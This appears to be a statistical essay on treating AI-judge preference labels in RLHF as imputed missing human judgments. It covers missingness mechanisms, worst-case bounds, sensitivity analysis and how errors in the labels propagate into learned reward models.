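# AI-Generated Preference Labels as Imputed Human Judgments

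## Preference labels, reward models and missing data

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels to train their models to give answers that people like. Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Because human labeling is slow and expensive, developers now often have another language model choose instead. No person has looked at those comparisons, so the model's choice stands in for the judgment a person might have made.

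Statisticians have dealt with similar gaps for decades in surveys with unanswered questions. An analyst who wants a complete dataset fills each blank with a guess based on the rest of the data, which is called imputation. Missing-data theory covers when a dataset completed this way gives correct answers and how much certainty is lost. The theory applies to preference data if a language model's choice is treated as an imputed value for a person's choice. The model is called the judge, its choice an AI label, and the person's choice a human label.

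### From a choice to a reward

To build a preference dataset, a developer takes a prompt, has one or more models write two responses, and shows both to an annotator, who picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking recent sources. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The label does not record the reason, which may have been the correct name, the caution or just the length.

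Annotation tools often record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. The developers then reduced each rating to a binary choice before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. The chosen response may also be poor, since the annotator only had to prefer it to the alternative.

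Most methods connect these choices to a numerical score through the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for the responses, and $r(x,A)$ for the score, or reward, of response $A$. The model assumes that

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the reward gap, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that a person prefers $A$ is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

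A reward model is a model that produces such scores. To train one on $n$ labeled comparisons, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response that won comparison $i$ and $y_i^{l}$ the one that lost. Suppose the scores currently favor $A$ by 2. A label for $A$ then adds about 0.13 to the sum, and a label for $B$ adds about 2.13, so that a contrary label pushes the two scores toward each other.

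As Liu and colleagues explain, the developer replaces the final layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number, the response's score. If only that layer changes during training, the training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. A developer can therefore learn from preference labels how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is on an absolute scale.

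Three training methods use these labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to human labels and then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps with AI labels as the main source of preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It treats the change in each response's log-probability since the start of training as the reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places these methods after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference labels mostly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

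### The same data as a table with gaps

Now put the comparisons in a table, one to a row, with a column for the human judgment. Call that judgment $Z$, equal to 1 if the person prefers $A$ and 0 if the person prefers $B$. Call the AI label $\hat Z$. A further column holds an indicator $R$, which equals 1 when somebody recorded a human judgment and 0 when nobody did. An invented extract might look like this:

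| Prompt | AI label | R | Human judgment | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a mortgage to a teenager | A | 1 | A | A |
| Summarize a news story | B | 1 | A | A |
| Write a condolence note | B | 0 | missing | B |
| Repair a spreadsheet formula | A | 0 | missing | A |

The last column follows the rule $R Z + (1-R)\hat Z$, which keeps the human label where there is one and uses the AI label elsewhere. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) uses this rule in tests of recommender systems, where most user-item pairs have no rating. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the data the analyst has for each row as the triple $(R, RZ, \hat Z)$, with $Y$ in place of $Z$. The product $RZ$ is zero wherever no human judgment was recorded.

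The second row matters because it is the only one in this extract where the judge and the annotator disagree, and the disagreement is visible only because both labeled the same comparison. If a developer relies on AI labels alone, $R$ is 0 in every row and the table contains no evidence of such disagreements.

A single human column is also a simplification, because different people can judge the same comparison. *Marformer* (2026), which presents a method for predicting missing ratings, uses conversations that 24 people and one language model rated on a four-point scale. The model rated every conversation, but at most three of the 24 people rated each one, so about 12.5% of the human cells in the table are filled. Preference datasets with one annotator per comparison are even sparser if the table includes a column for everyone who might have answered.

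### Judgment, probability and reward

The human label, what people prefer, and the reward are easy to confuse, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

The individual judgment is the response, $A$ or $B$, that one person chose, or would have chosen, on one occasion. The human preference probability is the chance that a person drawn from some population prefers $A$. If 70 of 100 annotators choose $A$, a good estimate is 0.7. The reward is a score that training fits to judgments about many prompts at once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, between $A$ and $B$.

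An AI label of $A$ for this comparison agrees with the majority and is wrong for 30 people. Whether it is a good imputation depends on which of the three quantities one wants to impute. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own symbol. It also distinguishes the label a judge outputs from the judge's probability of preferring the first response, which may differ from the human probability.

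A reward model can get preference probabilities wrong even when every label comes from a human. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each time by 60 to 40. Matching each preference would require a reward gap of about 0.41 in favor of the preferred response, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from the model's assumption that each response has a single score.

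*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another assumption behind the preference probability, that the target is stable. Under this assumption, each comparison has one fixed probability, and disagreement between annotators is noise around it. If that holds, an estimate from enough labels will approach the fixed probability. If a person's answer depends on fatigue or on the previous task, the missing judgment may have no single value, and it becomes unclear what an imputation should estimate.

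### Why a judgment is missing

The labeling mechanism is the process that determines which comparisons receive a human label. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst of the observed data may ignore such a process. Textbooks credit him with classifying these processes into three types, but not all of the terms are his. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and instead described data as "observed at random".

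Let $X$ be all the data available for a row whether or not a person judged it, including the prompt, the responses and the AI label.

Human labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if $P(R=1 \mid X, Z)$ is the same for every row. This happens, for example, when a developer sends a randomly chosen 5% of comparisons to annotators. The comparisons with and without human labels then differ only by chance.

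Human labels are missing at random (MAR) if $P(R=1 \mid X, Z) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. The chance that a row has a human label may vary, but only with variables the analyst observes. Suppose a developer sends people a random half of the medical prompts and a random tenth of the cooking prompts. Medical comparisons are then overrepresented among the human labels, but selection within each topic is random. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) makes this assumption and gives another example, common in practice, in which people receive the cases where the AI's prediction is most uncertain.

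Human judgments are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a human label depends on the unseen judgment, even among rows with the same $X$. For example, an annotator who prefers the ruder of two replies may press "skip" to hide that choice from an employer. Preferences for the ruder reply would then be missing more often than preferences for the politer one. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online textbook on imputation, gives an example from opinion research, where people with weaker opinions may respond less often.

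"At random" is a misleading name for the middle type, since an entirely predictable rule can satisfy it. Seaman and colleagues found that the literature also defines the term inconsistently. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A developer who assigns comparisons by a written rule based on $X$, and gets an answer to each one assigned, meets both definitions.

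Rubin showed that likelihood and Bayesian analyses can ignore the labeling mechanism if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from the ones under study. Analyses based on repeated sampling also need the data to be observed at random. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that any individual imputed label is correct, which is easy to forget when the labels come from a language model.

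The type of missingness also depends on which data the developer kept. If people were sent the comparisons on which the judge was least certain, the gaps are missing at random for an analyst who has the judge's certainty in the table, but may not be for an analyst who lacks it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the datasets open to analysis usually contain prompts, responses and choices, and often timestamps, but that they often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached annotators. An outsider can therefore see $R$ without having a record of what determined its value.

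### Filling the gaps once or several times

Single imputation fills in each missing value with one guess and then treats the completed data as if people had supplied all of it. An example is a training set with human labels for some comparisons and one AI label for each of the rest. Counting the guesses as observations makes the error bars too narrow, even when the guesses are good on average.

In multiple imputation, the analyst draws a plausible value for each gap in a table and repeats this to get several complete tables. The analyst then analyzes each table in the ordinary way and pools the results under rules that Donald Rubin set out in 1987. The recorded answers are the same in every table, but the imputed ones vary. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, from the same online textbook, gives the example of a disability survey in which someone reports being able to walk but leaves blank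 whether they can get up from a chair. The missing answer is almost certainly "yes", so nearly every table has it. If a growth study lacks a woman's height, knowing her sex narrows the range only a little, so the drawn heights differ a good deal between tables. The spread of the final results across tables measures how much the gaps matter.

For preferences, this would mean that a comparison on which people split 70 to 30 receives the label $A$ in about seven tables out of ten. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated draws, such as asking a judge the same question ten times, do not amount to multiple imputation in Rubin's sense.

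An ordinary imputation model learns from the complete rows of the same table and fills the gaps based on how people answered similar questions. An AI judge's labels depend instead on its own training and the wording of its instructions, and it may never have seen a human label from the table. Its labels can therefore be wrong in a consistent direction even when the comparisons people judged were chosen at random, which is the most favorable labeling mechanism.

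### A recent connection

Researchers were using AI judgments to fill gaps in human ratings before the practice was described as imputation. In search engine evaluations, people rate only some of the documents a system returns, and researchers used to drop the unrated ones or count them as irrelevant. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (2024) uses a language model to rate them instead.

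The explicit link between preference training and missing data dates from 2026. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study image generators, using a small set of image pairs that people compared and a large set that they did not. The obvious baseline, as they describe it, is to "impute" the missing human labels with synthetic ones. They argue that this is generally biased because a judge's errors are systematic and do not cancel out. One of their judges, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, tended to favor coherence and a consistent style and to give photorealism less weight than human raters did. Xia and colleagues work on text models and trace their correction to survey sampling and to weighting methods for missing data from the 1990s. Both methods build on weighting and correction, and neither involves drawing several completed sets of labels.

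*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) formally states a missing-at-random condition, with an indicator for which judgments exist. But in the problem it studies, people compare two AI-generated guesses at a true answer, and the aim is to spend a fixed annotation budget well.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) makes a closely related proposal for evaluation rather than training. Every item has an AI rating but only some have a human rating, and the goal is to estimate the human ratings for the full set. Kim objects to the usual routine, in which researchers compare a judge with experts on a convenient sample, find the agreement high enough, then discard the experts' ratings and use the judge alone. A single agreement figure can obscure large differences between dimensions. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts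 and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Work on the link to multiple imputation specifically is more recent and less extensive. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) describes a language model that answers a question from an incomplete text as an imputer that fills in the missing part without showing it. He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously made explicit the connection between multiple imputation and the uncertainty of language models. His experiments use factual questions with one right answer. Preferences are a harder case because two people with the same complete information can still choose differently.

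### What developers disclose about the mix

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published all of its human preference data along with an account of how it gathered them. NVIDIA has released the largest recent collections, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, both from 2025 publications, but they show only what one developer collected.

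The law has not helped much so far. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each published a document under the statute, but neither identified specific datasets. The documents list general categories, including synthetic data and data from users or human evaluators. These categories do not show what share of the data each one makes up, or which kind of label decided a given comparison.

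There is better evidence about the trend. Xia and colleagues describe developers as increasingly replacing or supplementing human feedback with automated judges, and the costs Lambert reports explain why. Serious use of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a contract of about half a million might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Many teams new to the work skip human labels and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Some preference labels come from neither people nor AI judges. In mathematics, for example, a program can mark the correct answer as preferred.

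Lambert says that buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. This matters for the table above because a discarded human label is also missing data, and somebody decided to discard it after seeing it. If that decision depended at all on which response the annotator chose, the missingness is informative, however carefully the developer drew the original sample.

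Nobody outside the companies can say what share of preference labels comes from AI. Treating these labels as imputed data also leaves three questions open. When is the fact that a human judgment is missing related to what that judgment would have been? How do errors in AI labels affect the learned reward, and does training reduce or amplify them? Can any imputation method, including multiple imputation, accurately represent the uncertainty in the result?

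## When the absence of a human judgment is informative

A developer can ignore the labeling mechanism if the missing judgments did not influence which ones went unrecorded. This depends largely on when the gap arose. A program that selects rows at random does so before anyone has read the answers, whereas an annotator who presses "skip" has read both and may already prefer one. The table sorts the common cases by type and lists the record an analyst needs before treating the gap as ignorable.

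| How the human label went missing | Usual type | What the developer must record |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample within a budget | MCAR | Which rows the program drew, including those nobody answered |
| Routing by prompt features or judge confidence | MAR | The features and scores as they stood at routing |
| Annotators skip, or see a tie | MNAR | Each skip or tie, as an answer of its own |
| Filtering by confidence or agreement | MNAR | The discarded labels |
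| Voluntary user feedback | MNAR | Everything that affects both the preference and the decision to respond, which is rarely possible |
| A topic that no person labeled | MAR in form only | No record is enough without some human labels |

### Gaps that arise before anyone reads the answers

Suppose a developer can afford human judgments for only 5,000 of its 100,000 comparisons and chooses which ones at random. Annotators return 4,600 judgments. The 95,000 that were never requested are missing completely at random, but the 400 that annotators failed to return may not be. An analyst who receives only the 4,600 judgments cannot tell which of the missing ones were requested.

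Routing sends people the comparisons for which a human label seems most useful. In one such scheme, Hybrid Preferences (Miranda et al., 2025), a model uses features of the comparisons to predict how well a reward model would perform under a given split between human and AI labels. The developer then adopts the split with the highest predicted performance.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, follow Miranda and colleagues in training on human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest, but select them differently. Their aim is to represent many individuals, each described by a user profile. A small language model predicts which response each individual would prefer, and three larger models predict the same thing. If $\hat p$ is the small model's probability for one response and $\mu$ is the average of the larger models' probabilities, the comparison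 receives the score

$$s = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2.$$

The score is the small model's expected squared error if the larger models are right on average. With $\mu = 0.8$, the score is 0.32 when the small model gives 0.4 and 0.16 when it also gives 0.8. The procedure raises the priority of individuals whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly and of any group the developer chooses to favor. It then picks comparisons one at a time until it has used the budget.

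With human labels on 20% of comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences from an existing dataset, so the experiments tested the routing rule, not how annotators behave.

Every input to the routing rule exists before any human labeling, so the human labels are missing at random for an analyst who has the models' predictions and the priority weights. If nobody saved the predictions, rerunning the judge may not recover them, because an updated judge can give different scores from the ones that determined the routing.

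### Gaps that arise afterward

Annotators may skip a comparison because they cannot decide. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, 30 choose A, 10 choose B and 60 skip. Of the 40 who answered, 75% chose A, which gives a reward gap of 1.10. If the 60 had been forced to choose and had split evenly, A would have had 60% and the gap would have been 0.41. The skips are informative even though the undecided people lean neither way, because half of those who would have chosen A answered, compared with a quarter of those who would have chosen B.

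A third button for "no preference" would close this gap, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let people express indifference. Some people who skip may also have no settled preference, in which case there is no judgment to impute.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large collection of preference labels made by people and models together. The team found many extremely ambiguous pairs in its pool and gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones. It discarded a pair if an annotator still could not determine which response was better. The priority order depends on attributes the team could save, while the discards depend on whether a person could decide after reading the answers. Both steps leave human labels concentrated on clear cases, where a model judge is likely to agree with people more often than elsewhere.

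Filtering by agreement can distort the reward even more. Suppose three people judge each comparison and the developer keeps only unanimous results. If 70% of the population prefers A, all three choose A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027. A therefore wins 93% of such comparisons that remain, and the reward gap is 2.54 instead of 0.85. Requiring three independent annotators to agree cubes the odds of each preference, which triples every reward gap. The developer can avoid this by keeping the split votes.

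Voluntary feedback is the hardest case because users decide whether to respond. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a public chatbot often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and reacted to the final, concrete answer. They typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative feedback also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the chatbot's developers stopped optimizing for these predictions directly and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses.

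An analyst who knows the stage of the conversation and the type of use can account for part of this selection. The rest depends on the user's satisfaction with the response, which is what the analyst wants to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the training signal is a heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Users rarely give hearts, but the developers chose them partly because they correlate with long-term satisfaction. A user who leaves no heart may be dissatisfied, or may be satisfied but not have bothered to leave one.

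### A blunt answer and a flattering one

Suppose 1,000 people see a blunt answer and a flattering answer to the same prompt, and half prefer each. If 40% of those who prefer the blunt answer respond, and 80% of those who prefer the flattering one do, the record contains 200 choices for the blunt answer and 400 for the flattering one. The blunt answer therefore gets 33% of the recorded choices, although 300 of the 400 people who did not respond, or 75%, prefer it.

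A developer who calibrates a judge on the recorded labels will fill the 400 gaps with labels that favor the blunt answer 33% of the time. The completed table will have about 333 labels for the blunt answer and 667 for the flattering one. The reward gap, which is the blunt answer's score minus the flattering answer's, is $\log(333/667)$, or −0.69. The correct value is 0 because the population is evenly divided, so training on this reward would wrongly push a model toward flattery.

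Comparing the judge with the human labels would not expose the error. A judge that filled the gaps correctly, at 75%, would look biased toward bluntness when checked against the labels of people who responded, and the developer would probably adjust it and make it less accurate. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts AI labels by their average error on a small human-labeled sample, has the same weakness when that sample comes from volunteers like these.

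Collecting more responses in the same way does not correct the estimate either, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the same wrong value. With 600 responses, the usual 95% interval for the blunt share runs from about 30% to 37%. With 60,000, it would extend less than half a percentage point either side of 33%.

The difficulty is that very different populations produce exactly the same record:

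| People who prefer the blunt answer | Response rate among them | Response rate among the others | Recorded choices, blunt to flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 200 to 400 |
| 33% | 60% | 60% | 200 to 400 |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 200 to 400 |
| 60% | 33% | 100% | 200 to 400 |

Let $p$ be the share who prefer the blunt answer, $a$ the response rate among them, and $b$ the response rate among the others. The record gives $pa = 0.2$ and $(1-p)b = 0.4$. These two equations have three unknowns, so they don't determine $p$, and a larger sample would only make the estimates of the two products more precise.

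This problem is general. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) cites a proof that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart with an identical fit to the observed data. The two differ only in what they predict for the missing values. In the table, the row with equal response rates is the MAR counterpart of the other three, so a statistical test on the recorded choices cannot distinguish the four rows.

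### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can still find the range of answers that the record allows. At one extreme, all 400 silent people prefer the flattering answer, and the blunt share is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. At the other, all 400 prefer the blunt answer, and the share is 60%. With $Z=1$ for a preference for the blunt answer and $R=1$ for a recorded choice, the bounds are

$$P(Z=1, R=1) \;\le\; P(Z=1) \;\le\; P(Z=1, R=1) + P(R=0).$$

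The width of the bounds equals the share of missing judgments, here 40 percentage points. The corresponding reward gap lies between −1.39 and 0.41, so we can't tell from the record even which answer people prefer.

This approach belongs to partial identification, the study of how far data and credible assumptions can narrow the range of a quantity they cannot determine exactly. The economist Charles Manski developed much of the field. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) dates the formal analysis to his 1989 work. He notes that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey considered worst-case errors from survey nonresponse in 1954, but that Cochran later thought the resulting values too large to be useful.

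Cochran's complaint applies to preference data. If people label only 5% of comparisons, the bounds are at least 95 percentage points wide. But a developer who chose that 5% at random and received every answer has a strong reason to assume that the missing judgments resemble the recorded ones. Manski accepts that assumption for ideal randomized experiments but considers it rarely credible when researchers merely observe who responds, as with voluntary feedback.

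Better records of why data are missing can narrow the bounds with weaker assumptions. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) separates reasons for nonresponse in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection and others because people had moved away. If a reason is unrelated to the outcome, the analyst can set aside the cases missing for that reason. Suppose server logs showed that random crashes caused 100 of the 400 gaps in the blunt and flattering example. The bounds for the other 900 people would then run from 22% to 56%.

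Raising the response rate also helps. Imagine that the developer pays a second random group of 1,000 people from the same population, and that 70% of those who prefer the blunt answer and 90% of the others respond. The record now has 350 votes for the blunt answer and 450 against, which gives bounds of 35% and 55%. Manski describes a general way to combine such groups. If they have the same preferences, the true value must lie inside every group's bounds, so the analyst can keep only the range where the bounds overlap. Assigning payment at random makes it credible that the groups have the same preferences.

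### Assumptions about the people who did not answer

Narrower conclusions require an assumption about the silent people, which an analyst can state in two ways. A selection model describes preferences in the whole population and then the chance of a response given each preference. In the example it consists of $p$, $a$ and $b$. A pattern-mixture model describes respondents and nonrespondents separately and averages them:

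$$P(Z=1) = 0.6 \times 0.333 + 0.4 \times q,$$

where $q$ is the blunt share among the silent people. The first form suits someone who knows how users decide to respond, and the second someone who can guess how nonrespondents differ. Neither makes the unknown quantity estimable from the record alone.

Sensitivity analysis examines how a conclusion changes under a range of assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) presents it as a less ambitious alternative to estimating the whole model, which would require strong assumptions. The odds ratio of a judgment being missing is a convenient quantity to vary. *Multiple Imputation for Non-Monotone Missing Not at Random Binary Data* (2023) uses the logarithm of this ratio and treats it as fixed and known in each run of the analysis.

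Call the ratio $\delta$. It is the odds of silence among people who prefer the blunt answer, divided by the odds of silence among the others. An odds ratio has the same value in both directions, so the odds of a blunt preference among silent people are $\delta$ times those among respondents. The respondents' odds are 200 to 400, or 0.5. If $\delta$ is 2, the silent people's odds are 1, and 200 of the 400 prefer the blunt answer. Adding the 200 recorded choices gives 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, and a reward gap of −0.41. Other values work the same way:

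| Odds ratio of silence, $\delta$ | Blunt share among the silent | Blunt share overall | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | −0.94 |
| 1 (missing at random) | 33% | 33% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 6 | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 86% | 54% | 0.17 |

The conclusion that most people prefer the flattering answer holds as long as $\delta$ is below 6. The analyst can then argue about whether 6 is plausible, which is more useful than arguing about whether the data are missing at random. A ratio of 6 corresponds here to response rates of 40% and 80%, so it is less extreme than it may sound.

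Allowing for informative missingness can also mislead. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, a survey asked people whether they favored independence and whether they would vote, since not voting would count as a "no". Verbeke and colleagues recount that the bounds on the "yes" share were 69.4% and 90.5%, and that models that all fit the observed answers perfectly gave estimates from 74% to 89%. The actual share was 88.5%. Two analyses that assumed missingness at random had given 88.3% and 89.2%, while one that allowed informative missingness had given 78.2%. Rubin and two coauthors concluded that missingness at random was plausible in this and similar cases.

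That is evidence against treating every missing answer as informative. But the vote supplied the missing answers, and developers seldom have anything comparable for preference labels. The closest substitute would be to follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents, which would work only if nearly all of them answered.

### Two attempts to model voluntary feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, fit selection models to simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They start from public responses scored by GPT-4 and count scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which gives a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. They then simulate users who are more likely to respond when dissatisfied, by a factor that varies by topic and reaches ten. In the simulated feedback, the satisfaction rate is 26%. Weighting each topic by its true share of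 conversations raises the estimate only to about 36%, because dissatisfied users are also more likely to respond within each topic.

For each topic, the model has two statistics, the number of responses and the number that are positive, but three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The blunt and flattering example has the same structure. Because two statistics can't determine three unknowns, Morandi and Viswanathan add outside assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to respond. The estimate becomes 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Across 50 simulations, intervals from this model always contained the true rate, while those from a model without the assumptions never did.

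The test favored the model with the added assumptions, because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2% and 12%, and the assumed 7% was exactly the average. When the researchers removed the extra responses from dissatisfied users, that model was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. They also say that operators can read the needed facts from any feedback channel. A dashboard shows how many conversations receive a thumbs-up, but calculating the response rate among satisfied users also requires knowing how many users were satisfied, which is the quantity being estimated.

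*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, which learns from user actions such as copying an answer. It scores single responses instead of comparing pairs. Users copy an answer only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to act, so those who don't copy fall into three groups: satisfied users who are not inclined to act, dissatisfied users who are, and dissatisfied users who are not. One small network estimates the chance that a user is satisfied from the prompt and response, and another estimates the chance that the user is inclined to act.

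Suppose these estimates are 60% and 30% for an answer that nobody copied. The chance of it not being copied is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.3$, or 0.82. Given that it wasn't copied, the chance that the user was satisfied is $0.6 \times 0.7 / 0.82$, or 51%. ImplicitRM gives the uncopied answer that much weight as a positive example, whereas a naive method would count it as entirely negative. It repeats the calculation as the two networks improve.

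Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets by hiding some of the positive labels. They measured the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Dataset | Uncopied answers counted as negative | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

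They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, another language model rated its safety at 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 when trained with the naive reward model.

The gains over naive training are large, but they do not show that the method can recover preferences when users' silence depends on their satisfaction. The method's derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user acts does not depend on whether they are satisfied, which is a missing-at-random assumption. The simulation instead made dissatisfied users half as likely to act as satisfied ones, then hid more positive labels at random. The proof that the training objective is unbiased also assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones.

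Even if acting and satisfaction are independent, we can estimate only the product of their probabilities from the copy records. A 60% chance of satisfaction and a 30% chance of acting produce copies 18% of the time, as do a 30% chance of satisfaction and a 60% chance of acting. Distinguishing these cases requires something other than the likelihood of the records, such as the starting point of training or what the underlying language model has already learned.

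### Topics with no human labels

Overlap is the condition that every kind of comparison has some chance of receiving a human label. In *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) assume both overlap, which they call positivity, and missingness at random. These requirements are separate. If no person labels any comparison about grief, the chance of a human label for those comparisons is zero whatever people prefer. This satisfies missingness at random, but the analyst learns nothing about people's preferences on the topic.

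To correct an AI judge's labels on grief, an analyst needs to know how they differ from human labels on grief, but no row contains both. Weighting fails too. If each comparison has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a human label, each labeled row can stand for ten, but if the chance is zero, there are no labeled rows to weight. The worst-case bounds for the topic therefore run from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trained for harmlessness without human harmlessness labels, is a prominent example of this gap.

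An analyst could borrow the judge's error rate from another topic, say cooking. This assumes that the judge errs in the same way on both topics, which the table can't be used to check. Weaker assumptions may still narrow the range. If 60% of people prefer the gentler of two replies about cooking, it may be reasonable to assume that at least 60% would prefer the gentler reply about grief. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

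Routing can destroy overlap even when every topic has some human labels. A rule that sends people only the 20% of comparisons with the highest scores gives the other 80% no chance of a human label. The selection method of Ding and colleagues has this problem because the models' predictions fully determine which comparisons it selects. The judge may be confidently wrong on some unselected comparisons, and the developer will not learn of those errors from the human labels.

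Dong and colleagues avoid this by choosing each row's label type at random, with probabilities that depend on the observed data. They also show that when the share of true answers in their data is negligible, the estimate no longer approaches the correct value as the dataset grows. A developer who prefers a fixed routing rule can use some of the human labels, for instance 2,000 of 20,000, on comparisons drawn at random from those the rule would leave to the judge.

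## How errors in AI labels reach the learned reward

Suppose a developer chooses at random which comparisons people label, so that this choice introduces no bias, and an AI judge labels the rest. The judge will still disagree with people on some comparisons. Training fits one reward model to all the labels, and some of the judge's errors cancel out, while others give the learned reward a lasting bias toward, say, longer answers. For a simple reward model, we can calculate which errors affect the learned reward.

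### What training on AI labels converges to

Suppose each response has numerical features, such as its length or the number of examples it gives. Let $d$ be the features of $A$ minus the features of $B$, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the features with weights $\theta$. The reward gap is then $\theta^\top d$. A developer who trains only the final layer of a reward model is fitting a logistic regression of this form. Assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with weights $\theta_0$. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, $g$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$, and $\tilde g$ is the probability that the judge does. Both vary between comparisons.

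Training adjusts the weights until the gradient of the log-likelihood averages zero. (Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to the score of a response.) One AI label contributes $(\hat Z - \sigma(\theta^\top d))\,d$, which is the label minus the predicted probability, times the feature difference. Over many comparisons the labels average out to $\tilde g$, so the weights approach the value $\theta_*$ that solves

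$$E\big[(\tilde g - \sigma(\theta_*^\top d))\, d\big] = 0.$$

If $\tilde g = g$ for every comparison, $\theta_0$ solves this equation and the AI labels lead to the right reward. If the two differ slightly, $\theta_*$ lies near $\theta_0$, and we can approximate the predicted probability by a straight line:

$$\sigma(\theta_*^\top d) \approx g + g(1-g)\, d^\top(\theta_* - \theta_0).$$

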